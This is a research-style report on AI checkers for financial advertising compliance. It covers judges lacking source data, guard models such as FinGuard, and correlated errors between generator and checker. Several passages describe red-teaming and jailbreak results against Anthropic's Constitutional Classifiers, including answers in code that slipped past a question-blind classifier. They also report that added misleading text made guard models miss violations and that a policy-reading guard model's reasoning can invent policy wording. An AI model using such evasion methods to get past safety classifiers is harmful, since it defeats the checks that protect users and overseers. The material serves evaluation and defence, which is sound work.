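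Relying on templates is a fault in how the approver worked, and the finished text may not show it. A promotion based on a good template probably contains all the required wording, so it might pass a checker more easily than one written from scratch. A firm that accepts a checker's verdict instead of doing its own checks would make much the same mistake.

### How much a judge loses without the source

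Kumar and colleagues, from the company Hosho, measured how a judge is affected by lacking the source material that a text has to agree with. They gave the judge each text twice, once without the source material and once with it. They used seven public benchmarks, covering tasks such as question answering, news summaries and translation. Each benchmark either already had correct labels or had answers that a program could score. None of them contained compliance text.

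In one example, someone asked an AI assistant the typical cost of adding a second storey to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that received only this reply found no error in three runs. When Kumar and colleagues added the passages, the judge flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply had sounded careful, and a cautiously worded advertisement could get past a text-only checker for the same reason.

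The clearest figures come from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of correct items that the judge doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, which Voboril used at Erste Bank, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document the scores differed by at most 0.022. On another benchmark, Opus 4.8 had an F1 of 0.217 without the source, while a cheaper judge reached 0.336 with it. A bank therefore can't make up for missing inputs simply by buying a better model.

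A missing source causes false alarms as well as misses. On news summaries, the judge flagged 80% of correct sentences without the article and 31% with it, though it also found a slightly smaller share of the errors when it had the article. On a benchmark of AI assistants' answers, the source's effect on recall depended on how Kumar and colleagues matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors. When a small model decided whether each complaint identified the error, recall rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. When any overlapping quotation counted, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it, because a judge that objects to most of a text will usually quote the faulty part somewhere. A checker that sees only the text may therefore give its reviewers many baseless objections.

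Acting on those objections can make a text worse. In a test of following instructions, a model revised its answers after receiving a judge's report, and a program counted how many requirements the answers met. When the judge had seen only the answers, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. The revisions met 90 requirements that the original answers had missed, but failed 331 that the originals had met. When the model was told to revise without a report, the share rose to 87%. In a smaller test, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, which is closer to how firms use judges, and the share still fell by 8 percentage points. A generator that revised an advertisement on the advice of a checker without product data could similarly remove correct statements.

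### Connecting the checker to the facts

A firm usually has much of the missing information and can give the checker access to it, so none of this is a permanent limit on AI checkers.

| Case | What the firm can connect | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A good year from a poor fund | The fund's full performance record | Which period gives a fair impression |
| "The UK's cheapest" | Dated prices from competitors | Which customers and services to compare |
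| A promotion for professionals | The distribution list and each client's category | Whether the firm categorised the clients correctly |
| Messages about winning funds only | A log of all messages and the funds they mention | Whether the selection misleads clients |

Ordinary code can easily do some of the resulting checks, such as calculating a five-year return, looking up whether a recipient is a retail client, or counting how often each fund appears in the log. Checks that require a language model to compare a claim with a document are less reliable. In the test of 1,100 claims, false alarms on supported claims fell from 43% to 15% when the judge had the document. Combined with the balanced accuracies, those rates imply that the judge's recall on unsupported claims rose from 56–60% to 70–74%, so it still missed more than a quarter of them even with the right document.

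The firm also has to give the checker the right document. Kumar and colleagues found that the correct source reduced false alarms from 12.4 to 7.5 per error-free answer, while a source for a different question raised them to 20.9. A fact sheet for the wrong fund could have a similar effect.

To save money, a firm might give the checker only the passages most relevant to the draft. In the same study, the three source sentences nearest each claim made up 11% of the source and preserved 98% of the recall. But the errors in that benchmark were in statements that appeared in the answers. If an advertisement omits a commission, the source passage about it may not resemble any sentence in the advertisement, so this selection could leave it out. The full product file is probably safer, since adding ten irrelevant documents to the source lowered the judge's recall by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

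A firm could also give the checker previously approved advertisements to compare against. When the judge had a correct reference summary as well as the news article, it flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone, apparently because it flagged anything the reference didn't mention. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer. If this carries over to compliance, an approved text would be useful for checking a prescribed risk warning, which has one correct form, but a poor guide to whether a whole advertisement is balanced.

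A checker that relies on the firm's records is also exposed to errors in them. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm review client categorisation in corporate finance firms* reports that some firms had assessed clients superficially or used invalid criteria, including when classing them as professional. A retail investor wrongly classed as professional would pass an automated audience check every time. Outside evidence can be unreliable too. Alternative Credit Investor's *FCA censures London Capital & Finance* (2023) reports that the company used bondholders' money to fund "seemingly independent" comparison websites, which displayed its minibonds next to safer investments with lower returns. A checker that accepted such a site as evidence would have confirmed the comparison.

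Some facts don't exist yet when a firm approves a promotion. Equity for Growth could not have given a checker the final commission on each minibond, because it depended on how many investors would come through each seller. The FCA expected the documents to disclose the range of possible commissions and explain that the total was still unknown. To see that this disclosure was needed, someone had to consider what an investor would need to know before deciding whether to invest.

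The firm's records also do not show how readers will understand a promotion, unless the firm has asked them. Tuahene (2026), in *FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow-ups in accordance with Consumer Duty*, reports that the regulator's review of consumer understanding also criticised firms for overemphasising benefits and not following up enough with consumers. A checker might notice the emphasis on benefits, but it cannot tell from the text how that emphasis affects readers.

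## How well guard models detect violations

A checker that has all the relevant facts still has to recognise a breach. Researchers have measured this ability most thoroughly in guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as allowed or not allowed. The main finance tests use chatbot conversations rather than finished financial promotions, so they are only an indirect guide to compliance work.

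### General guard models on financial text

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the financial data company Bloomberg tested four guard models on financial material. They first listed the content risks that matter to investment firms and their technology suppliers, such as disclosing confidential information or recommending a trade. They then collected examples from four red-teaming events, in which participants tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. The participants typed 10,400 inputs, and the systems gave 7,340 outputs. Human annotators judged 5,898 of the inputs and 772 of the outputs unsafe.

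The guard models came from Meta, NVIDIA and Google, which had trained them on general harms such as violence and hate speech. Gehrmann and colleagues ran each model in a default setting, which used its own categories, and an expanded setting, which added Bloomberg's financial categories to the prompt. They also ran the models on 649 ordinary business queries, written by subject experts, that a guard model should not flag. The results on outputs are more relevant here because a generator's draft is an output.

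| Guard model and setting | Recall on outputs | Precision on outputs | Ordinary queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, default | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, default | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.2% |
| AEGIS, default | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma, default | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard, expanded | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, expanded | 0.13 | 0.39 | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, expanded | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.8% |
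| ShieldGemma, expanded | 0.25 | 0.18 | 32.8% |

The best recall on outputs was 0.25, so even that setting missed about 579 of the 772 unsafe answers. Its precision of 0.18 implies roughly 880 false alarms, and it also flagged almost a third of the ordinary queries. It flagged about 15% of all outputs. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 15% of the unsafe ones, so the model did only a little better than chance.

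Adding the financial categories to the prompt made little difference for the other three models. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training had fixed the models' criteria for a violation too firmly for a prompt to change them. ShieldGemma in its expanded setting flagged 73% of the inputs that sought investment advice or help with a transaction, such as a question about whether to buy a particular fund today. The other setups flagged 35% at most. None of them flagged a question about how to keep a breach of environmental and social standards out of a quarterly disclosure.

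On subjects they had been trained to cover, the models also scored lower than their developers had reported. The developers' F1 scores on their own test sets were 0.94 for Llama Guard 3, 0.83 for ShieldGemma and 0.76 for AEGIS. On Bloomberg's closest category, which covers violence, weapons, self-harm and similar topics, the scores were 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58. A vendor's score on its own test set may therefore be a poor guide to how well its checker will work at a particular firm.

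These models are old, and "unsafe" in this test often meant unsuitable for the product rather than unlawful. A research tool that recommends a share may cause serious problems for the company that runs it, but investment advisers recommend shares as a normal part of their job. The low recall still shows that general categories of harm leave out most of what a financial firm needs to catch.

Some guard models did much better in a larger test. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 of them across eight fields. The finance items came from five policy documents, including FINRA's 2025 oversight report, and the published finance score pools all five. IBM's Granite Guardian (the 3-billion-parameter version) had an F1 of 90.4 out of 100 and a recall of 86.0%. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had an F1 of 64.1 and a recall of 53.0%, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety detected no violations.

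The high scores are less relevant to compliance than the FINRA source suggests. The language model that extracted the rules from the documents was prompted to look only for ways someone could use AI to commit financial misconduct, such as insider trading or money laundering, and to ignore routine compliance, such as suitability disclosures to clients. That would exclude most of what FINRA requires of an advertisement. The test items were requests for help with wrongdoing, reworded to sound well-intentioned, along with an assistant's replies. Granite Guardian can evidently recognise a disguised request to falsify accounts, but that task is closer to detecting the general crimes that guard models already cover than to judging whether an advertisement is balanced.

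Guard models with similar F1 scores can also make very different errors. Llama Guard 2 scored 64.6 on finance, almost the same as Bedrock Guardrail. If half the items were harmless, as the test's design intended, the published figures imply that Llama Guard 2 caught 83% of the violations and flagged about 73% of the harmless items, while Bedrock Guardrail caught 53% and flagged about 12%. A guard model that flagged every item would then have scored 66.7, higher than either.

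Kang and colleagues also took violations that five of the best guard models had all caught and added text designed to mislead the models. In finance, WildGuard then missed 4% of these violations and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 84%, so a model that scores well on ordinary text can still fail against deliberate evasion.

### FinGuard, a guard model trained on financial rules

The obvious remedy is to train a guard model on financial regulation, as *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did for China. Qwen3.5, a large language model with 397 billion parameters, extracted prohibited practices from 3,120 documents published by Chinese financial regulators. Software grouped similar practices, and three senior financial experts corrected the grouping, which had 11 main categories and 35 subcategories.

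The same model then wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot to help break the rules. It rewrote many of them to hide the intention, and wrote a compliant counterpart for each one. For example, the counterpart of "How to fabricate financial statements" was a question about how to identify fabricated statements. Because the two questions share most of their words, a classifier can't tell them apart by looking for words like "fabricate". Several language models, including versions with their safety training removed, answered the questions. A group of Qwen models labelled the answers by majority vote.

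Dou and colleagues set aside 1,050 question-answer pairs for testing, and three experts labelled each pair independently. The experts initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs on which they could not agree, which left 1,020. They judged that 72.9% of the questions and 30.9% of the answers broke a rule. In 2.9% of the pairs, the question was harmless but the answer was not.

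The guard model, FinGuard, has only 8 billion parameters. It was first trained on about 496,000 labelled examples and then through self-play, in which it alternately wrote questions and classified them. Self-play gave the highest reward for writing questions that the model classified correctly about half the time, which kept the practice material difficult.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for FinGuard and some of the models it was compared with. The last row is calculated from the share of violations in the test.

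| Model | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| FinGuard before self-play | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, from which FinGuard was built | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Flagging everything | 84.4 | 47.2 |

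The scores on answers are the closest to a test of AI-written drafts, and FinGuard beat GPT-5.1 by 21 points on them. The scores on questions are inflated because almost three quarters of the questions were violations. A program that flagged every question would have outscored all the general-purpose models, as well as FinGuard before its self-play. On answers, GPT-5.1 and the large Qwen model did clearly better than flagging everything would have, but far worse than FinGuard.

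Dou and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately for these tests, but the F1 scores limit how low recall could be. Precision can't exceed 100%, so FinGuard's F1 of 85.4 requires a recall of at least about 75%, which means it missed at most about a quarter of the rule-breaking answers. By the same calculation, GPT-5.1 could have missed up to 53% of them.

In one test question, a user asks how to reduce false alarms in a payment approval system, suggests making its risk checks less sensitive for certain partners, and adds that nobody is trying to bypass compliance. The experts labelled this a failure of internal control. FinGuard flagged it, but the large Qwen model and two smaller models classified it as safe. General models can apparently miss a violation when the user gives a persuasive reason for the proposed change.

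FinGuard's advantage is partly due to the test. It was trained on text from the same process that produced the test pairs, while GPT-5.1 relied on a prompt. The competing guard models ran with their own standard prompts, which describe general harms. Discarding the 30 disputed pairs also removed some of the hardest cases. A firm that trained a checker on synthetic drafts and then used it on real ones would probably see a lower score.

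FinGuard's F1 on questions also varied by subject, from 82.1 for corruption and improper benefits to 96.3 for data security. Dou and colleagues attribute this to how clearly the rules define a violation. They say data security depends more on fixed procedures, while corruption depends more on intent and context. Each category contained only 58 to 149 pairs, so some of the variation is probably chance. But the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, "fair, clear and not misleading" would be among the harder standards to check.

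FinGuard was much weaker on policies it had not trained on. Dou and colleagues took ten policy documents from new sources, and three experts wrote 100 questions that violated the documents' consumer protection rules. FinGuard scored 68.4 on these questions, and 93.6 after further self-play based on the new documents, with no new human labels. Every question was a violation, so false alarms were impossible, and the scores correspond to catching 52 and then 88 of the 100 violations. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100. The self-play also included compliant questions, which makes it less likely that the model simply learned to flag more, but the test can't rule this out.

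FinGuard also covers only Chinese text and Chinese rules as they stood when the documents were collected. Its developers did not test it against general methods of evading guard models. Much stronger general-purpose models have come out since the ones in the comparison. The Erste Bank prototype used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, but its test was too small to show how far the gap with specialised models has closed.

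### What the error rates mean for 10,000 drafts

If FinGuard's precision and recall on answers were equal, it would catch about 85% of violations and flag 6% or 7% of compliant answers. Suppose a firm has a slightly better checker for its promotions, which catches 85% of violations and flags 5% of compliant drafts. The firm runs 10,000 drafts through the checker and releases every draft that passes.

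| | 10% of drafts contain a violation | 1% of drafts contain a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 100 |
| Violations caught | 850 | 85 |
| Violations released | 150 | 15 |
| Compliant drafts flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 65% | 15% |

The general formula, with *v* as the share of drafts that contain a violation, is:

precision = (recall × *v*) ÷ (recall × *v* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *v*))

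At the lower violation rate, the firm releases far fewer bad promotions, but most of the checker's flags are wrong. A reviewer would see almost six false alarms for every real violation and may start dismissing flags too quickly. To get precision back to 65%, the firm would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45% without losing any recall. Gehrmann and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one query in 10,000 is malicious and a guard model wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Even with perfect recall, the model blocks about 100 harmless queries for each malicious one.

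The calculation assumes that recall stays the same when violations become rarer, but it could easily fall. A better generator would probably stop making obvious mistakes first, such as leaving out a standard risk warning, so the remaining violations would be subtle. If the checker caught only half of the 100 violations in the second column, the firm would release the other 50 and precision would drop to 9%.

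It also matters whether the 5% applies to a whole draft or to each rule. Erste Bank's checker, for example, tests each document against 36 rules. If a checker like this wrongly flagged 5% of compliant documents on each rule, and the errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on 84% of compliant documents. Keeping the rate for whole documents at 5% would require a rate of about 0.14% per rule. The 84% is probably too high, because the errors would overlap somewhat. One confusing sentence might trigger several rules. A firm comparing two vendors' false-alarm rates therefore needs to know whether they are per draft or per check.

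### Classifiers that AI developers use on their own models

Some AI developers report much lower false-alarm rates for the classifiers that protect their own chatbots. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the best documented of these, stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after their "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. For example, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but restricts explaining how to acquire or purify dangerous ones.

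*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train classifiers from this list. A language model writes questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other steps translate and paraphrase the examples and add known methods of evading safeguards, to make the training data more varied. The training set also includes many ordinary conversations, so that the classifiers learn not to flag them. One classifier reads what the user writes, and a second scores the answer as the chatbot produces it and can stop it partway through.

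In the first of two tests of the first generation, the developers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works on most questions in a field. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, but none obtained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text to the user for a while after the classifier had flagged it. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

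The developers ran automated tests on a later version that refused less often. With the classifiers, the chatbot refused over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% without them. The protected chatbot also refused an additional 0.38% of real user traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. These figures are often quoted with the 3,000 hours of human attacks, which were made on a different version. Anthropic also reports that participants in a bug bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak.

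The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier that read only the question and another that read only the answer. An attacker could therefore get the chatbot to answer in code, and the answer would look innocent to the classifier that had not read the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This helped for the same reason that a compliance judge does better when it has the source document.

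Reading both together took about 50% more computation, so they added a lightweight first stage that reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more computationally demanding classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's own internal calculations while it writes. The chatbot already does these calculations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

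The next table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
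| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Good evidence shows that the final system greatly reduces the computation needed for checking. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. During a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifier ran on real traffic without blocking anything, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

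The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic says the refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the first generation's, which is true compared with the published figure of 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also tested the first-generation system with a different threshold, and its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from where the developers set the threshold. The number of vulnerabilities found is also small. If the final system were as easy to break as the first, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

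Even so, a refusal rate of 0.05% is a hundredth of the false-alarm rate in the example with 10,000 drafts. At that rate, with the same recall of 85% and violations in 1% of drafts, a firm would see about five false alarms alongside 85 real violations, and precision would rise from 15% to 94%.

### Guard models that read a written policy

Anthropic's classifiers need retraining whenever the rules change. Guard models that take a written policy as input would suit compliance departments better, because regulators often amend their rulebooks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that anyone can download and run. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies, then outputs a verdict and its reasoning. Both models are based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding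 verdicts that matched those of human experts.

The published results come from content moderation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to classify a text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal tool scored 52.2%.

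These scores are low partly because one mistake under any policy made the whole answer wrong. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per test. If there were five and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. If there were ten, it would mean about 93%. The test is still a fair comparison for a compliance checker, because an advertisement also has to satisfy every rule that applies to it. On two public sets of moderation examples, both models had F1 scores between 79% and 83%.

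OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than a model that reasons from the policy. FinGuard's results are consistent with this. Reasoning about every text also takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total, and the company often uses smaller classifiers to choose which texts need this reasoning.

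According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning can also contain invented material, including wording that does not reflect the policy it was given. A compliance officer who reads a convincing explanation might assume that it quotes a real requirement. Software could check that any quoted passage appears in the rulebook, but this would not show that the model had applied it correctly.

In October 2026, *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues) tested whether such models use the policy at all. The researchers asked five models whether each of about 4,000 cases, from 20 fields including finance and data protection, complied with a rule. They then asked again after deleting the rule, replacing it with one from a different field, or reversing it by changing "must" to "must not".

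Across all five models, deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of verdicts, replacing it changed 8.2%, and reversing it changed 7.0%. The four general-purpose models were 90% to 92% accurate with the correct rule, and stayed within four percentage points of that without any rule. The guard model, Llama Guard 3, was only 51% accurate because it labelled almost every case compliant.

The test put Llama Guard 3 at a disadvantage, because Meta built it for a fixed list of harms and it had to use a custom category here. The general-purpose models probably did not need the rule in most cases, because they could decide from the facts and from what they had learned about the law in training. Deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in no more than 187 cases for any general-purpose model. A model might also reasonably ignore a reversed rule because it makes no sense. Sadhu and colleagues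 accept that an unchanged verdict does not prove that the model ignored the rule. All five models are old, and the largest has 70 billion parameters.

The result matters most when a rule changes, as the British rule on representative APRs did in November 2026. A checker that relies on what it learned in training could still flag lenders for omitting the word "representative" when they no longer need it, even with the new rule in its prompt. Testing the checker on older cases would not reveal the problem. Prompting the models to pay closer attention to the rule did not reliably help in this study, so adding an amendment to the prompt may not be enough to update a checker.

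### Whether results on weapons carry over to advertising

Anthropic's classifiers are far more accurate than any system in the finance tests. Whether a bank could expect similar accuracy depends on how closely its task resembles blocking help with weapons.

The training method probably carries over to compliance. FinGuard used much the same method, in which a language model turns written rules into matched examples of violations and compliant text, and a smaller model learns from them. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on answers from 22.9 to 85.4. Compliance may be easier in one respect. Anthropic's classifiers have to withstand people who spend hours trying to defeat them, but AI-drafted advertisements are not usually written to get past a checker. A firm also chooses its generator and can give its checker the instructions and the product data.

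The false-alarm rate is much less likely to carry over to compliance checking. Very few chatbot conversations involve chemical weapons, so a classifier can easily pass nearly all of them. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned legitimate but sensitive chemistry, and the classifier wrongly refused half of those, its refusal rate over all traffic would still be only 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues give some evidence of this effect. When they set a probe and a larger classifier to refuse the same share of general conversations, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. By contrast, every draft a compliance checker reads promotes a financial product, and a compliant advertisement may differ from a misleading one by a single sentence.

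The violations also differ. Dangerous instructions appear in the text and are dangerous whoever reads them. An advertisement may mislead only through what it omits, which leaves a classifier that looks for prohibited content with nothing to find. Experts may also disagree about whether an omission matters, as FinGuard's experts initially did on about 13% of labels, and a checker can't be much more consistent than the people whose verdicts it learns from.

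The two tests also define success differently. Anthropic's attackers needed detailed answers to most of the questions on a list, because making a weapon takes many steps. A classifier that misses one answer but stops the next few still mostly works, whereas in advertising a single missed sentence can be a complete violation. A firm therefore can't treat the count of one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts as a miss rate when estimating how many bad promotions would get through.

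For these reasons, the design is a better guide for compliance than the figures. A firm could run a small classifier trained on its own rules over every draft, and send the doubtful ones to a stronger judge with access to the product file. The classifier would have to flag far more than 5.5% of drafts, because any violation it misses never reaches the judge. The probe would be harder to copy because it needs access to the generator's internal calculations, which a firm that uses a vendor's model over the internet normally doesn't have.

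## Errors that generator and checker share

A checker's recall on a test set measures how well it catches violations that someone usually wrote on purpose or had a model write. There are good reasons to doubt that it will do equally well on a generator's own mistakes, though the case for pairing the two assumes that it will.

### The argument for a second AI

Suppose that 10% of a generator's drafts break a rule. The argument for adding a checker goes roughly as follows:

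1. The checker catches 85% of the violations in a test set.
2. It will also catch 85% of the violations that this generator makes.
3. Only 15% of the generator's violations will therefore get through, so 1.5% of all drafts will go out with a violation.

A firm can measure the 85%, but it can only assume that the figure holds for its own generator. That assumption fails if the generator and checker share errors, meaning they go wrong on the same items more often than they would by chance.

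In the Capital One test, a model broke the rules deliberately, whereas a generator told to follow the rules breaks them by accident. It usually avoids the problems it can recognise, so the ones left in the draft are mostly those it can't. A checker trained on similar text may not recognise them either.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern in tests of 37 models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. Newer reasoning models often check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of answers from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from older Llama and Qwen models. When the newer models then checked their own finished answers, the extra check barely helped. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models had already corrected most of the errors they could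 find.

The 85% may also be too high because the generator has improved. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could find errors in one another's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. All three found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. A firm that tests its checker on an old generator's drafts may therefore overestimate how well it will catch errors in the new generator's drafts.

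### Calculating joint failure

The harm from shared errors depends on how strongly the generator's and checker's failures are correlated. A firm can measure this correlation using a single set of drafting tasks, each with one rule that the draft could break. For example, a task might be to advertise an account with no charges for six months, under a rule that the advertisement must give the date when charges begin. The generator fails if its draft breaks the rule, and the checker fails if it would pass a draft that breaks the rule. The firm can test the checker on every task, including those the generator gets right, by giving it a prepared draft that contains the violation.

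Then *p* is the share of tasks on which the generator fails, *q* is the share on which the checker fails, and *r* is the correlation between their failures over the same tasks. If *r* is 0, the generator fails no more often on the checker's difficult tasks than on the others. The share of tasks on which both fail is:

P(both fail) = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The product *pq* is the result for independent failures. The other term is the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two failures. With *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.15, *pq* is 0.015 and the square root is about 0.107. If *r* is 0.3, the result is:

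0.015 + 0.3 × 0.107 ≈ 0.047

So 4.7% of drafts go out with a violation instead of 1.5%. The table gives the results for other correlations.

| Correlation *r* | Violations released per 10,000 drafts | Share of the generator's violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 257 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 471 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 686 | 69% |
| 0.79 (the maximum here) | 1,000 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the checker catches 85% of violations in the prepared drafts but only 53% of those the generator makes. Testing on prepared drafts alone would not reveal this difference. The calculation also assumes that the checker responds to the generator's draft as it would to the prepared one. If the generator's violations are subtler, the true catch rate is below 53%.

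The checker is still worth having at this correlation because it removes more than half of the violations. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an argument about AI code review, claims that the joint miss rate of two correlated models approaches the miss rate of either one alone, but that is true only when the correlation is close to its maximum.

A weak correlation can matter more as generators improve. Dividing the formula by *p* gives the share of the generator's violations that the checker misses:

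*q* + *r*√(*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)

When *r* is 0.1, the checker misses 26% of the generator's violations if the generator fails on 10% of tasks, and 51% if it fails on only 1%. The lower failure rate still reduces the number of violations released per 10,000 drafts from 257 to 51, but only 15 would be released at that rate if the generator's and checker's errors were independent.

### What engineers learned from duplicate software

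Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The method was supposed to make safety-critical software much more reliable, because separate teams would seldom make the same mistake.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a theory of how often such versions fail together. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, their key idea was that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Two independently written versions both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

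P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate. The same reasoning applies to a generator and a checker. In the invented example below, a fifth of the drafting tasks are hard for both models, perhaps because the rule concerns an omission. The two models fail independently of each other within the hard tasks and within the rest.

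| | 8,000 routine tasks | 2,000 hard tasks | All 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator breaks the rule | 2% | 42% | 10% |
| Checker would pass the violation | 5% | 55% | 15% |
| Violations released | 8 | 462 | 470 |

The result is 4.7% again, so having items that are hard for both models is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.3, even if the models come from different companies and share no training data.

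Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to versions built by different methods, which may tend to fail on different inputs. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose the firm replaces the checker with one that misses violations on 17.5% of the routine tasks but only 5% of the hard ones. Its average miss rate is still 15%, but the firm releases 70 violations instead of 470. A rule-to-code checker with an explicit condition for the date when charges begin might perform this way. A firm choosing between two checkers with the same recall should prefer the one that catches more violations on the tasks where its generator makes the most errors.

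The best-known experiment is in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

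The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight versions failed at once. If every version had failed independently on 1% of tests, a higher rate than any of them had, a test that eight or more versions failed would occur in only about one of every 5,000 repetitions of the whole experiment. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

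Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy. The theory doesn't depend on who was right, because it requires only that some inputs are harder than others. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later suggested that minor differences in how teams develop the software would do little to reduce correlated failures. The equivalent in compliance would be giving one model two differently worded prompts and treating the results as two opinions.

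### How similar language models' errors are

Language models have more in common than the students did, since they learn from overlapping text with similar methods. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between the errors of 15 current models from nine providers. On a mixture of general and mathematical questions, the correlation averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Changing supplier therefore lowered the correlation only slightly.

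These correlations are the same kind as *r* in the joint-failure formula, but they compare models answering the same questions. Writing an advertisement and checking one are different tasks, so the correlation between a generator and a checker could be lower. If it were as high as 0.38 to 0.46, the checker in the example would miss 56% to 64% of the generator's violations.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

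The 60% figure describes what happens after both models have failed, while *r* describes how often they fail on the same items, so the figure can't go into the joint-failure formula. It does make chance an unlikely explanation for the errors, because models with unrelated weaknesses would spread their wrong answers more evenly.

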